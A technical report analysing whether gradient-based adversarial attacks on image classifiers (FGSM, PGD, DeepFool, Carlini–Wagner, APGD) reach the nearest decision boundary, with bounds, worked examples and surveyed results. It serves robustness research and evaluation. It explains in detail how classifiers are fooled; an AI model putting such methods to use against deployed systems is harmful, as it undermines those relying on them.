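# Do gradient-based adversarial attacks all find the nearest decision boundary?

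## The attacks, the decision boundary and four claims about what they share

An adversarial attack on an image classifier takes an image that the classifier labels correctly and alters it slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier labels it wrongly. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first reported the effect in deep neural networks. Most strong attacks since then find the alteration by following a gradient. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 gradient-based attacks in 102 implementations.

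A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, each with its own label. Some gradient-based attacks aim to push an image over the nearest border, though they don't always do so. Others have different goals, although the same description is often used for all of them.

### Classifiers, margins and distances

In this report, a classifier is a neural network that takes an image as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1 and gives each class a raw score, called a logit. The class with the highest logit is the predicted label. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

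The margin of an image is the logit of its correct class minus the highest of the other logits. It is positive when the network classifies the image correctly and negative when it doesn't. The decision boundary is the set of images at which two classes tie for the highest logit, so the margin is zero where the correct class is one of the two. To fool the network on an image it classifies correctly, an attacker has to make the margin negative.

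An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 pixel values, and altering them at random is rarely effective. The input gradient makes the search practical because it gives the rate at which some function of the network's output changes as each pixel value rises. One backward pass through the network computes this rate for every pixel value. An attacker can use the gradient to decrease the margin or to increase the cross-entropy loss, the usual training objective, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.

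Whether a perturbation (the list of changes to the pixel values) is slight depends on how its size is measured. Three norms are common. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Some attacks use L0, a count of the changed pixels, which is not strictly a norm. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) remarked that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly, and they declined to say which is best.

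With a norm chosen, the boundary distance of an image *x* is the answer to a minimisation problem:

*d*(*x*) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which label(*x* + δ) ≠ label(*x*)

Here δ is the perturbation and ‖δ‖ is its size. Attacks on images usually also require *x* + δ to be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) formulates the problem in the L2 norm and calls the answer the robustness of the classifier at *x*. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, describes the exact problem as intractable in general, because the network is not a convex function and the image has so many dimensions. Attacks therefore approximate the solution.

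### Two families of attack

The attacks fall into two families. Minimum-norm attacks minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the label changing, and fixed-budget attacks maximise a loss while keeping ‖δ‖ within a set budget ε. Cinà and colleagues present the two as different ways to handle the same trade-off, since a more confident mistake generally requires a larger perturbation. The division is still in use, for example in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025).

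*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the simplest and best-known fixed-budget attack. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss once and shifts every pixel value by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) replaced the single step with many small ones. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2017) made this iterated version, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard test. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced APGD, a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically.

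The minimum-norm family is older and more varied.

- Szegedy and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of distance and loss with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser whose name the attack has kept.
- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the network as linear near the current point, steps to where the boundary would then lie, and repeats.
- JSMA, from Papernot and colleagues (2016), changes a few influential pixels at a time and tries to keep their number small.
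- The attacks of Carlini and Wagner, usually called CW, minimise distance plus a penalty on the logits that disappears once the label has changed.
- Later designs include DDN (Rony and colleagues, 2019), which adjusts the direction and the length of the perturbation separately, FAB (Croce and Hein, 2020) and FMN (Pintor and colleagues, 2021). A recent one is σ-zero (Cinà and colleagues, 2024), built for L0.

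### Four claims in place of one

Whether these attacks all do the same thing depends on what "the same thing" means. It can mean at least four things, and two attacks may be the same in one sense but not in another.

The weakest claim is that all the attacks follow *the same signal*, the input gradient of some function that tracks the margin. With only two classes, this follows almost directly from algebra. The cross-entropy loss is then log(1 + e^(−*m*)), where *m* is the margin, so the gradients of the loss and the margin lie along the same line. With more classes they may not, because the loss gradient combines contributions from every wrong class, weighted by probability, while the margin gradient involves only the highest-scoring wrong class. Small angles between the gradients that different attacks use at the same image would support the claim. A network on which one attack's gradient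 is useless while another's still helps find adversarial examples would count against it. Such networks are plausible because of gradient masking, in which the gradient is tiny, noisy or misleading even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

The two families of attack have different formulas, but they may still solve *the same objective*. If a fixed-budget attack minimised the margin perfectly within every budget, the smallest budget at which it reached the boundary would be exactly the boundary distance, and a search over budgets would turn it into a minimum-norm attack. Cinà and colleagues run fixed-budget attacks with such a search: they double the budget after a failure, halve it after a success, and close in on the threshold by binary search. If this gives the same distances as a good minimum-norm attack, the two objectives differ largely in how they are formulated.

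Most fixed-budget attacks were built around the cross-entropy loss, and the highest loss does not always mean a wrong label, which weakens their link to the minimum-norm problem. With ten classes, if the correct class has probability 0.40 and the other nine share the rest equally, the label is right and the loss is 0.92. If the correct class has 0.45 and one rival has 0.55, the label is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximised the loss would return the first image, even though it is classified correctly. A run at one large budget, with no search for a smaller one that works, is even further from the minimum-norm problem. A large negative margin at its endpoint would show that it had gone well past the boundary.

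The claim closest to the everyday picture is that the attacks reach *the same crossing point*, and that this point is the nearest one. The crossing point is where an attack's path, or the straight line from the original image to the attack's result, meets the decision boundary. A successful fixed-budget attack generally ends some way past the boundary, so comparing its endpoint with DeepFool's would not show whether the two attacks crossed at the same point. The decisive test is to take a network small enough for an exact solver to find the true nearest point, then check each attack's crossing point against it. Equal distances are weaker evidence, because two attacks can cross at the same distance in quite different places. The comparison also has to stay within one norm, since the nearest point in L2 is generally not the nearest in L-infinity.

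Finally, the attacks might cross the boundary in different places but exploit *the same geometric features* of it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that the minimal L2 perturbations for different images span only a low-dimensional subspace of the input space. The claim would gain support if perturbations from FGSM, PGD and CW also fell mostly within that subspace, far more than random perturbations of equal size do. It would lose support if flattening the boundary, or removing some feature from the data, stopped one attack but not another. This claim is the easiest to confirm by accident, because any attack that fools a network exploits something about its boundary, so it is informative only if it specifies the feature in advance.

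Whether one of the four claims is true doesn't determine whether the others are. Two attacks that follow the same gradient under different norms will change the pixels by different amounts and can cross the boundary at points far apart. Attacks with different objectives can also cross it at the same point. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a classifier with one flat boundary, in that it produces the most damaging perturbation within its L-infinity budget. Its path also runs through the nearest boundary point in that norm, although finding that point is not FGSM's objective.

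### The case for a common mechanism, and the case against

Researchers who favour a common mechanism start from the idea that trained networks seem simple near real images. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are too linear to resist attack, because tiny changes that agree with the gradient add up over thousands of pixels to a large change in the output. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues treated L-BFGS and FGSM as competing estimates of the minimal perturbation, and judged FGSM's to be coarse. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that PGD reached similar loss values from many random starting points, and suggested that a network robust to PGD would be robust to every attack that relies on first-order (gradient) information. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues write that in most networks the minimal L2 perturbation and the loss gradient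 are closely aligned, because the loss is approximately linear near the image.

This is a good argument that the attacks share a signal, and perhaps features, but a much weaker argument that they cross the boundary at the same point. Adversarial examples with similar loss values need not be close together. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves held that adversarial examples fill broad subspaces and that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the specific point it reaches, which would give the nearest boundary point no special importance.

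The case against comes largely from researchers with a security background, who see no reason for an attacker to stop at the boundary. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli wrote that the main misconception about these attacks is that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They traced it to the early work, which studied the stability of networks and was never meant as a security assessment. They argued that a real attacker would more plausibly maximise the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), Demontis and colleagues likewise called maximum-confidence attacks "substantially different" from minimum-distance ones and held that they tend to be better at fooling other networks as well. Carlini and Wagner said that FGSM was designed for speed, not to produce minimal perturbations.

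Even attacks that aim for the nearest point on the decision boundary may not reach it. DeepFool is greedy, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say it is not guaranteed to find the optimum. Carlini and Wagner start their L2 attack from several random points because gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum.

Some early numbers are weaker evidence of a difference between attacks than they appear. On a small network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.2 times the L2 length of the image, against 1.0 for FGSM. But they ran FGSM at a single budget, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, and measured its perturbations in L2, although FGSM was designed for L-infinity. Most images would have crossed the boundary at a smaller budget, so the fivefold gap reflects how far FGSM overshot the boundary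 and doesn't show where it crossed.

### Why the answer matters in practice

Researchers commonly report a classifier's robustness as the share of test images it still labels correctly under a fixed-budget attack, such as one with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Others report the mean or median size of the perturbations that a minimum-norm attack finds. If every attack found the nearest boundary point, both figures could be computed from the same set of boundary distances, and any one attack could replace the others. In practice, a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the boundary distance, equal to the size of the perturbation it found. When an attack fails, the boundary may be far away or the attack may have missed it. A weak attack therefore makes a network look more robust than it is, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warned early on that imprecise methods could lead to misleading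 conclusions about robustness. The natural precaution is to run several attacks and keep the smallest successful perturbation for each image. Cinà and colleagues use this method to build the reference against which they score every attack.

A defence can appear to work because attacks fail to find adversarial examples that are still nearby, as happened with defensive distillation. This method trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first one. According to Carlini and Wagner, it cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%, but their own attacks succeeded on 100% of images, with or without distillation. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues distinguish "true" robustness, which requires pushing the boundary away from the data, from a "false" sense of robustness, in which a defence blocks a particular attack.

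A defence that moves the boundary away in one norm should hold against every attack in that norm, whatever signal or objective the attack uses, because no perturbation within the budget reaches the boundary any more. It may not hold in a different norm. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, is among the most effective defences known, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that training against L-infinity perturbations may do little to protect against L1 perturbations.

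## Theory: what the attacks do when the boundary is flat, and how far bending changes it

Even for the simplest classifier, with two classes and a flat boundary, the nearest boundary point depends on the norm. Attacks that use the same norm all reach the same point on this boundary. Adding a third class or bending the boundary is enough to make them reach different points, although with a gentle bend they still cross at nearly the same distance.

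### Two classes and a flat boundary

A linear classifier with two classes has the margin

*m*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*

where *w* holds one weight per pixel value, *w*·*x* is the sum of the pixel values times their weights, and *b* is a constant. The gradient of the margin is *w* at every image. If an image has margin *m*, any perturbation δ with *w*·δ = −*m* takes it to the boundary, and the nearest boundary point belongs to the smallest such δ.

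How small δ can be depends on how much a perturbation of a given size can change the margin. The dual norm of *w*, written *D* here, is the largest value that *w*·δ can take when δ has size 1. A perturbation of size ‖δ‖ lowers the margin by at most *D* × ‖δ‖, so the boundary distance is

*d*(*x*) = *m* / *D*

The L-infinity norm measures only the largest change to any pixel value. Once one pixel value has moved by some amount, all the others can move just as far without increasing the norm, so the best perturbation moves every pixel value by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the margin. *D* is then the sum of the absolute weights, which is the L1 norm of *w*. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so the best perturbation changes only the pixel value with the largest absolute weight, and *D* is the L-infinity norm of *w*. The L2 norm is its own dual, so *D* is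 the L2 norm of *w*, and the best perturbation points along −*w*.

Take *w* = (3, 4) and a margin of 5.

| Norm | *D* | Boundary distance | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 5 | 1 | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| L-infinity | 7 | 5/7 ≈ 0.714 | (−0.714, −0.714) |
| L1 | 4 | 1.25 | (0, −1.25) |

Each perturbation lowers the margin by exactly 5, and each reaches a different point on the same straight boundary.

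The choice of norm matters more for real images than in the two-pixel example, where the L-infinity perturbation in the table has an L2 length of 1.01, barely more than the minimum. If *w* has thousands of entries drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the angle between *w* and its vector of signs is about 37 degrees (a cosine of √(2/π), or about 0.80), so the sign step has to be 25% longer in L2 than the step along *w*. With the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, the step along *w* is about three times as large in L-infinity as the sign step. The smallest L1 perturbation is almost at right angles to *w*, with a cosine of about 0.07, though on real images an L1 attack has to spread its changes over several pixels because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. The gradients of trained networks may not look Gaussian, and the angle between a gradient and its vector of signs grows as the entries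 become more unequal in size.

With two classes and a fixed norm, all the attacks share a direction and differ only in how far they go, because the gradients of the loss and the margin both lie along *w*. In L-infinity, FGSM and every step of PGD move along −sign(*w*). In L2, DeepFool and PGD move along −*w*, and the smallest perturbation that the Carlini and Wagner attack searches for lies in that direction too. FGSM's sign step points to the nearest boundary point in L-infinity, but not in L2.

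The same formulas also underlie attacks without access to gradients. In *GeoDA*, Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) attack classifiers that reveal only the predicted label. They use many queries to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary, then move along that direction for L2 or along the signs of its components for L-infinity. They note that the result is exact only if the boundary is flat, so they repeat the procedure from each new boundary point to correct for curvature.

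### A third class

Suppose the image is at the origin, and the correct class's logit exceeds class A's by 2 − *x*₁ and class B's by 3 − 3*x*₂. Both boundaries are flat. At the image, class A has a higher logit than class B, since its gap to the correct class is 2 and class B's is 3. But class B's gap can close three times as fast with distance, so its boundary is 1 away while class A's is 2 away. The nearest boundary point is (0, 1).

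An attack that follows the gradient of the margin moves toward class A, the higher-scoring rival, and crosses its boundary at (2, 0), twice as far as necessary. The cross-entropy gradient weights the two rivals by their probabilities, which are in the ratio e⁻² to e⁻³, or 0.135 to 0.050. Multiplying these weights by the slopes 1 and 3 gives the direction (0.135, 0.149), and a single step that way crosses class B's boundary at a distance of about 1.35. DeepFool divides each gap by its slope, which gives 2/1 for A and 3/3 for B, and picks B because its boundary is nearer.

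| Method (all in L2) | Crossing point | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the margin's gradient | (2, 0) | 2 |
| One cross-entropy step | (0.91, 1) | 1.35 |
| Very many tiny cross-entropy steps | (0.34, 1) | 1.06 |
| Exact maximum of cross-entropy, at the smallest budget that works | (0.05, 1) | 1.001 |
| DeepFool's comparison of classes | (0, 1) | 1 |

The three cross-entropy rows use the same loss. As the image approaches class B's boundary, class B's probability grows and the gradient turns towards class B, so an attack that recomputes the gradient loses much less than one that doesn't. An attack that solved its fixed-budget problem perfectly would lose almost nothing. On this classifier the two objectives are nearly equivalent, and most of the single-step attack's error comes from using the gradient only once.

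Recomputing doesn't correct the attack on the margin, because class A remains the leading rival all the way to (2, 0). Every boundary point near (2, 0) is farther from the image than (2, 0) is, so a minimum-norm attack could settle there. Shifting the start by a little more than 1/3 along *x*₂ would make class B the leading rival and send the attack toward the nearest boundary, which illustrates why Carlini and Wagner start from several random points. The cross-entropy gradient happens to do well in L-infinity. Its signs are (1, 1), so FGSM crosses the boundary at (1, 1), at the true L-infinity distance of 1, although the change to *x*₁ doesn't help it cross.

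*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) proves the general rule for linear classifiers in L2: the nearest class is the one with the smallest ratio of logit gap to gradient difference. DeepFool and FAB apply this rule at every step, while MALT applies it once, at the original image, to choose which classes to attack. The paper compares MALT with AutoAttack, the standard ensemble of attacks for benchmarks, whose targeted attacks try the nine incorrect classes with the highest logits. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the paper shows two images where AutoAttack failed and the classes that worked ranked 18th and 52nd by logit.

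Such images are rare, at least on the networks tested. On nine robust networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the new ranking lowered the measured accuracy by 0 to 0.07 percentage points. Nine tries usually include a class that works, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the single highest logit points to the wrong class. The ranking also comes from a lemma about L2, but the attacks had an L-infinity budget, for which the right divisor is the L1 norm of the gradient difference.

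### How far bending moves the boundary

When a network's margin is not linear, *m*/*D* is an estimate. In L2 the estimate is *m*/*G*, where *G* is the length of the margin's gradient at the image. If the second derivative of the margin for one rival class lies between −*H* and *H* along any straight line near the image, the gradient can change only so fast, and this limit turns the estimate into two bounds.

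After a move of length *t* in any direction, the margin is at least *m* − *Gt* − *Ht*²/2. The boundary therefore cannot be closer than the point at which this expression reaches zero:

*d*(*x*) ≥ (√(*G*² + 2*Hm*) − *G*) / *H*

After a move of length *t* straight against the gradient, the margin is at most *m* − *Gt* + *Ht*²/2, so the boundary cannot be farther than the point at which that expression reaches zero:

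*d*(*x*) ≤ (*G* − √(*G*² − 2*Hm*)) / *H*

The upper bound exists only if *G*² is at least 2*Hm*. Otherwise the margin may level off before it reaches zero, and a straight line along the gradient may never cross the boundary.

With *m* = 1, *G* = 2 and *H* = 1, the linear estimate is 0.5 and the true distance lies between 0.449 and 0.586. A line along the initial gradient also crosses the boundary within 0.586, so an attack that follows it overshoots the true distance by at most about 30%. In general, the accuracy of the linear estimate depends on the ratio κ = *Hm*/*G*², which is 0.25 here. When κ is small, the true distance differs from the linear estimate by at most about κ/2 as a fraction of that estimate.

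Direction is much less certain than distance. The same inequalities imply that the cosine of the angle between the gradient line and the direction of the nearest point is at least √(1 − 2κ), which for κ = 0.25 rules out only angles above 45 degrees. For example, the margin 1 − 2*x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ has these values of *m*, *G* and *H* at the origin. The gradient line crosses the boundary at (0.5, 0). The nearest boundary point, (0.475, −0.107), is at a distance of 0.487, which is less than 3% closer, but its direction differs from the gradient line by almost 13 degrees.

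In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) derive a similar pair of bounds for two classes, using the loss instead of the margin and assuming that the loss is exactly quadratic near the image. Their lower bound has the same form as the one above, and for a loss that has to rise by 1, with a gradient of length 2 and a largest curvature of 1, it is again 0.449. Their upper bound comes from moving the image in the direction in which the loss curves upwards most, so it depends on the angle between that direction and the gradient. If the two directions coincide, the bounds are equal and give the exact distance. On CIFAR-10 they measured an average cosine of this angle of 0.43 for a normally trained network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning (a few extra rounds of training on attacked images). In the numerical example, those cosines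 would give upper bounds of about 0.80 and 0.49.

The cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier is curved, because it contains a logarithm and an exponential, even though the decision boundary is flat. Large curvature in the loss is therefore not by itself evidence that the boundary is bent.

In these bounds, less curvature means a more distant boundary if the loss and its gradient at the image stay the same, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that near-linear behaviour helps robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues instead blamed adversarial examples on too much linearity. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because the distance to the boundary also depends on the gradient's length. A linear function with a long gradient and a small margin has a very close boundary, and bending only adjusts that distance. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues likewise caution that a curved boundary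 is not generally easier to attack than a flat one, because the difficulty depends on how far away the boundary is.

The bounds also predict that the gap between simple and elaborate attacks should shrink as a network becomes flatter. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found this in 2018 with a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10. At an L-infinity budget of 4/255, the normally trained network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.2% under PGD with 20 steps. After adversarial fine-tuning, which sharply reduced the curvature of the loss, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. The two attacks then succeeded on nearly the same share of images, but success rates don't show whether they crossed the boundary at the same points.

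A usable *H* is hard to find in practice. Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The logits of such a network are linear within small regions, so the second derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined where those regions meet. For these networks, *H* has to describe how much the gradient changes over a step of realistic length. For smooth networks, *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) combines limits on the curvature of each layer into a limit for the whole network. Like the lower bound above, this limit is used to certify a radius within which no perturbation changes the label.

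### Networks with random weights

In one setting, theory can show that κ is small instead of assuming it. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) study a network with one hidden layer of *k* units. The hidden weights are random Gaussians, each hidden unit's output gets a random sign, and the sign of the network's single output is the label. The input has *d* entries and length √*d*. The paper proves that, with high probability, one step along the gradient changes the label, and that the step's length stays constant as *d* grows. The perturbation therefore shrinks like 1/√*d* relative to the input.

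The theorem has two versions. For a smooth activation function (the function each hidden unit applies to its input), the width *k* can range from a modest constant to almost exponential in *d*. For ReLU units, *k* must be somewhat larger than *d* and well below exp(*d*^0.24). Bubeck and colleagues also tested random networks experimentally. With one hidden layer and both *d* and *k* above 50, a gradient step changed the label of every input they tried. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way at larger sizes.

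The explanation fits the bounds above. In the smooth case, the output has constant size, its gradient has roughly constant length, and its second derivative is only about 1/√*d*, so κ tends to zero as *d* grows. The gradient line should then cross the boundary very near the nearest point, in both direction and distance. Such a network is the most favorable case for the idea that gradient attacks find the nearest boundary.

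The theorem itself does not show that the gradient step finds the nearest boundary point. The step in the proof is at least ten times as long as the linear estimate requires, so it lands well past the boundary. Bubeck and colleagues remark that for ReLU networks they could instead have used one fixed direction for all inputs, the sum of the hidden units' weight vectors, each multiplied by the sign of its unit's output weight. By a short calculation, this direction is about 45 degrees from the gradient in a wide network, so it crosses the boundary about 1.4 times as far away. Both crossings count as close under the theorem, which ignores constant factors, but they are different points.

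Later work removed most of the restrictions on the network's shape. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers, with constants that worsen as layers are added. They also proved that some limit on depth is necessary, because a random ReLU network whose depth grows as a suitable power of *d* computes an almost constant function and has no adversarial examples. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width. Their proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, so it guarantees a nearby crossing in that direction but does not rule out a closer one in another.

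A similar result for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole image, came later. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (February 2026) proved that a single gradient step of near-minimal L2 length also changes the label in these networks, with probability at least 0.95. They assume a fixed depth, layers that don't widen much from one to the next, and a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU. "Near-minimal" again refers to the order of magnitude. Even for a random linear classifier, no perturbation much shorter than the input's length divided by √*d* is likely to change the label.

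These networks are all untrained. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to practice. It covers trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer, provided that training moves each unit's weights only slightly from their random start. This is called lazy training, and a very wide network can fit its data this way. In this regime, a single gradient step still changes the label, whatever algorithm trained the network. In the paper's experiments, though, accuracy under attack rose when the weights were free to move farther. Bubeck and colleagues point out that adversarial training can make a network resist single gradient steps while attacks with many steps still succeed. For networks trained in the ordinary way, no theorem gives the size of κ, so it has to be measured.

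## How FGSM and PGD move through the input space

The decision boundary does not appear in the update rules of FGSM, PGD or their successors. How well these attacks solve the nearest-boundary problem depends on which loss they increase and how close they get to the best perturbation within each budget ε.

### From one step to many

Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM's sign step by linearising the loss at the image:

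*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*L*(*x*))

Here *L* is the cross-entropy loss and ∇*L* is its gradient with respect to the input. The allowed L-infinity ball is a cube centred on the image, with sides of length 2ε, and FGSM moves to one of its corners in one step.

FGSM's single step is only as reliable as the linear approximation it uses. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The paper treats this as a refutation of the linear explanation of adversarial examples, which goes too far if its test counts linear pieces, because a line can cross many pieces whose gradients barely differ. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) provide more telling evidence in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, where they attacked an Inception v3 network on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. With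 a budget of 2 on the 0–255 pixel scale, FGSM halved the network's accuracy, which then stayed at about the same level up to a budget of 32. If the margin fell linearly along FGSM's path, sixteen times the budget should have fooled many more images.

Their remedy, the basic iterative method (BIM), takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = clip(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ)))

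Clipping moves any pixel value more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range. Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of 1 on the 0–255 scale and, for budgets up to 16, took 1.25 × ε steps so that the path could reach the edge of the ball. BIM beat FGSM at budgets below 48 and stopped improving above that.

PGD usually begins with a random start, shifting each pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε. It then repeats the signed step and the clipping. For other norms, PGD replaces the clipping with a projection, which moves any point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it.

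The step size α remains a free choice. Croce and Hein (2020) found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that the loss levels off after a few iterations for all but extremely small steps. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) begins with a step size of 2ε, enough to cross the whole ball, and adds momentum by mixing a quarter of the previous move into each update. At preset checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. After each halving it returns to the highest-loss point found so far. APGD with cross-entropy did better than the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks.

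### One path, step by step

Suppose the margin is linear near a CIFAR-10 image and the boundary is 3/255 away. The budget is 8/255 and each step is 2/255. If the margin is scaled so that moving every pixel value by 1/255 in the most damaging direction lowers it by 1, the margin at the image is 3. The random-start figures in the table are averages over the pixel values. Random shifts to thousands of pixel values nearly cancel, so the random start itself hardly changes the margin.

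| Steps taken | Margin, starting at the image | Margin, starting at a random point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −3 | −1.9 |
| 4 | −5 | −3.0 |
| 6 | −5 | −4.5 |
| 8 | −5 | −5.0 |
| 10 | −5 | −5.0 |

Both paths cross the boundary during the second step and keep going because the loss is still rising. On the path that starts at the image, every pixel value reaches the edge of its allowed range after four steps, and clipping cancels every later step. The path from the random start takes eight steps to get there because some pixel values begin at the opposite edge. Both paths finish in the same corner of the cube, 8/255 from the image, which is 2.7 times as far as the boundary.

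The path doesn't slow down at the boundary. The sign operation discards the length of the gradient, so steps are the same length on both sides of the boundary, and the number of steps doesn't depend on when the label changes. Some variants, however, stop early. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a version of PGD that stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image, or a few steps later, to find gentler examples for adversarial training.

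Stopping PGD early doesn't give the distance to the boundary if the path began at a random point. Out of 3,072 pixel values, a few will start almost 8/255 from their original values, so the perturbation has nearly its full L-infinity size before the first step. The path in the right-hand column therefore crosses the boundary about 8/255 from the image, although the nearest boundary point is 3/255 away. The straight line from the image to the endpoint crosses at that nearest point. On a real network, where the boundary bends, the straight line may also miss the nearest point.

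### Searching for the right budget

The strongest argument that fixed-budget attacks solve the nearest-boundary problem is short. Let *M*(ε) be the lowest margin that any perturbation of size ε or less can produce. Below the boundary distance *d*, no perturbation reaches the boundary, so *M*(ε) is positive. At ε = *d* the ball just touches the boundary, and because the margin changes continuously, *M*(*d*) is exactly zero. Hence

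*d* = the smallest ε for which *M*(ε) ≤ 0

and the perturbation that achieves this minimum leads to a nearest boundary point. If an attacker could compute *M*, a binary search over budgets from 0 to 16/255 would fix the distance to within about 0.06/255 after eight halvings.

The same link holds for a whole test set. When the share of images that the network still classifies correctly is plotted against the budget, the area under the curve is the average boundary distance, counting images misclassified before any attack as zero. Cinà and colleagues rank attacks from both families by a rescaled version of this area, computed from the distances that each attack finds.

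The argument requires the attack to find the global minimum of the margin at every budget the search tries. If the attack misses an adversarial example that exists, the search moves on to larger budgets and overstates the distance to the boundary. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) proves that attacking a ReLU classifier is NP-hard, so no known efficient method finds the global minimum for every network. This is a worst-case result, and the problem may be much easier for trained networks.

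The search over budgets is also necessary, because even a perfect attack can pick the wrong direction if its budget is wrong. Suppose an image with two pixel values is at the origin, the correct class leads class A by 1 − *x*₁, and it leads class B by 4 − 2*x*₂. The nearest boundary point in L2 belongs to class A, at a distance of 1. With a budget of 4, however, a perfect attack moves towards class B, because it can reduce the margin to −4 in that direction but only to −3 towards class A. The line back to the image crosses class B's boundary at a distance of 2, twice the distance to the nearest boundary.

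*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses this link in a training method that tries to increase each training image's boundary distance, up to a cap. The method relies on the paper's proof that reducing the loss at the nearest boundary point moves the boundary away. To approximate that point, it runs PGD with a starting budget, then searches along the line from the image to the result until the loss reaches its boundary value. This approximation can have the error shown in the example above, but the method stores the distance it finds for each image and uses it as the starting budget the next time the image comes up. If the network changes slowly, the budget should settle near the image's boundary distance, where the two problems have the same solution. Ding and colleagues say they cannot guarantee the best perturbation.

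They also used the link to analyse ordinary adversarial training, which gives every image the same budget. If the budget equals an image's boundary distance, a successful training update increases that distance. If the budget is smaller, the update increases a lower bound on the distance. If it is larger, the update increases only an upper bound, so the distance itself may shrink. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this prediction. They followed 500 training images and estimated the distances with DDN, a minimum-norm attack. After training with a fixed L2 budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the images were still less than 0.05 from the boundary, compared with 20.4% after training with their own method. Training with an L-infinity budget of 24/255 from the start left the network with 10.9% accuracy on unaltered images, about what guessing would give. When they instead raised the budget gradually over 50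 epochs, accuracy was 58.4%.

### Cross-entropy with more than two classes

The equivalence applies to the margin, but PGD normally raises the cross-entropy, which depends on all the logits. Ding and colleagues relate the two using a soft margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other logits. The cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* is the soft margin, so raising the cross-entropy is the same as lowering the soft margin. The soft margin is never above the true margin and is at most log(*K* − 1) below it for *K* classes. This maximum gap is zero for two classes, 2.2 for ten and 6.9 for a thousand.

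The soft margin is zero where the correct class has a probability of one half. With ten classes, a class can have a much lower probability and still be the most probable. A cross-entropy below log 2, or 0.69, therefore guarantees a correct label, and one above log 10, or 2.30, guarantees a wrong one. Between these values the label could be either. This ambiguity matters in a search for the smallest budget that works, because the search ends at the boundary, where the loss is always in this range. It hardly matters for an attack that ends deep inside another class's region, where the loss is far above the range.

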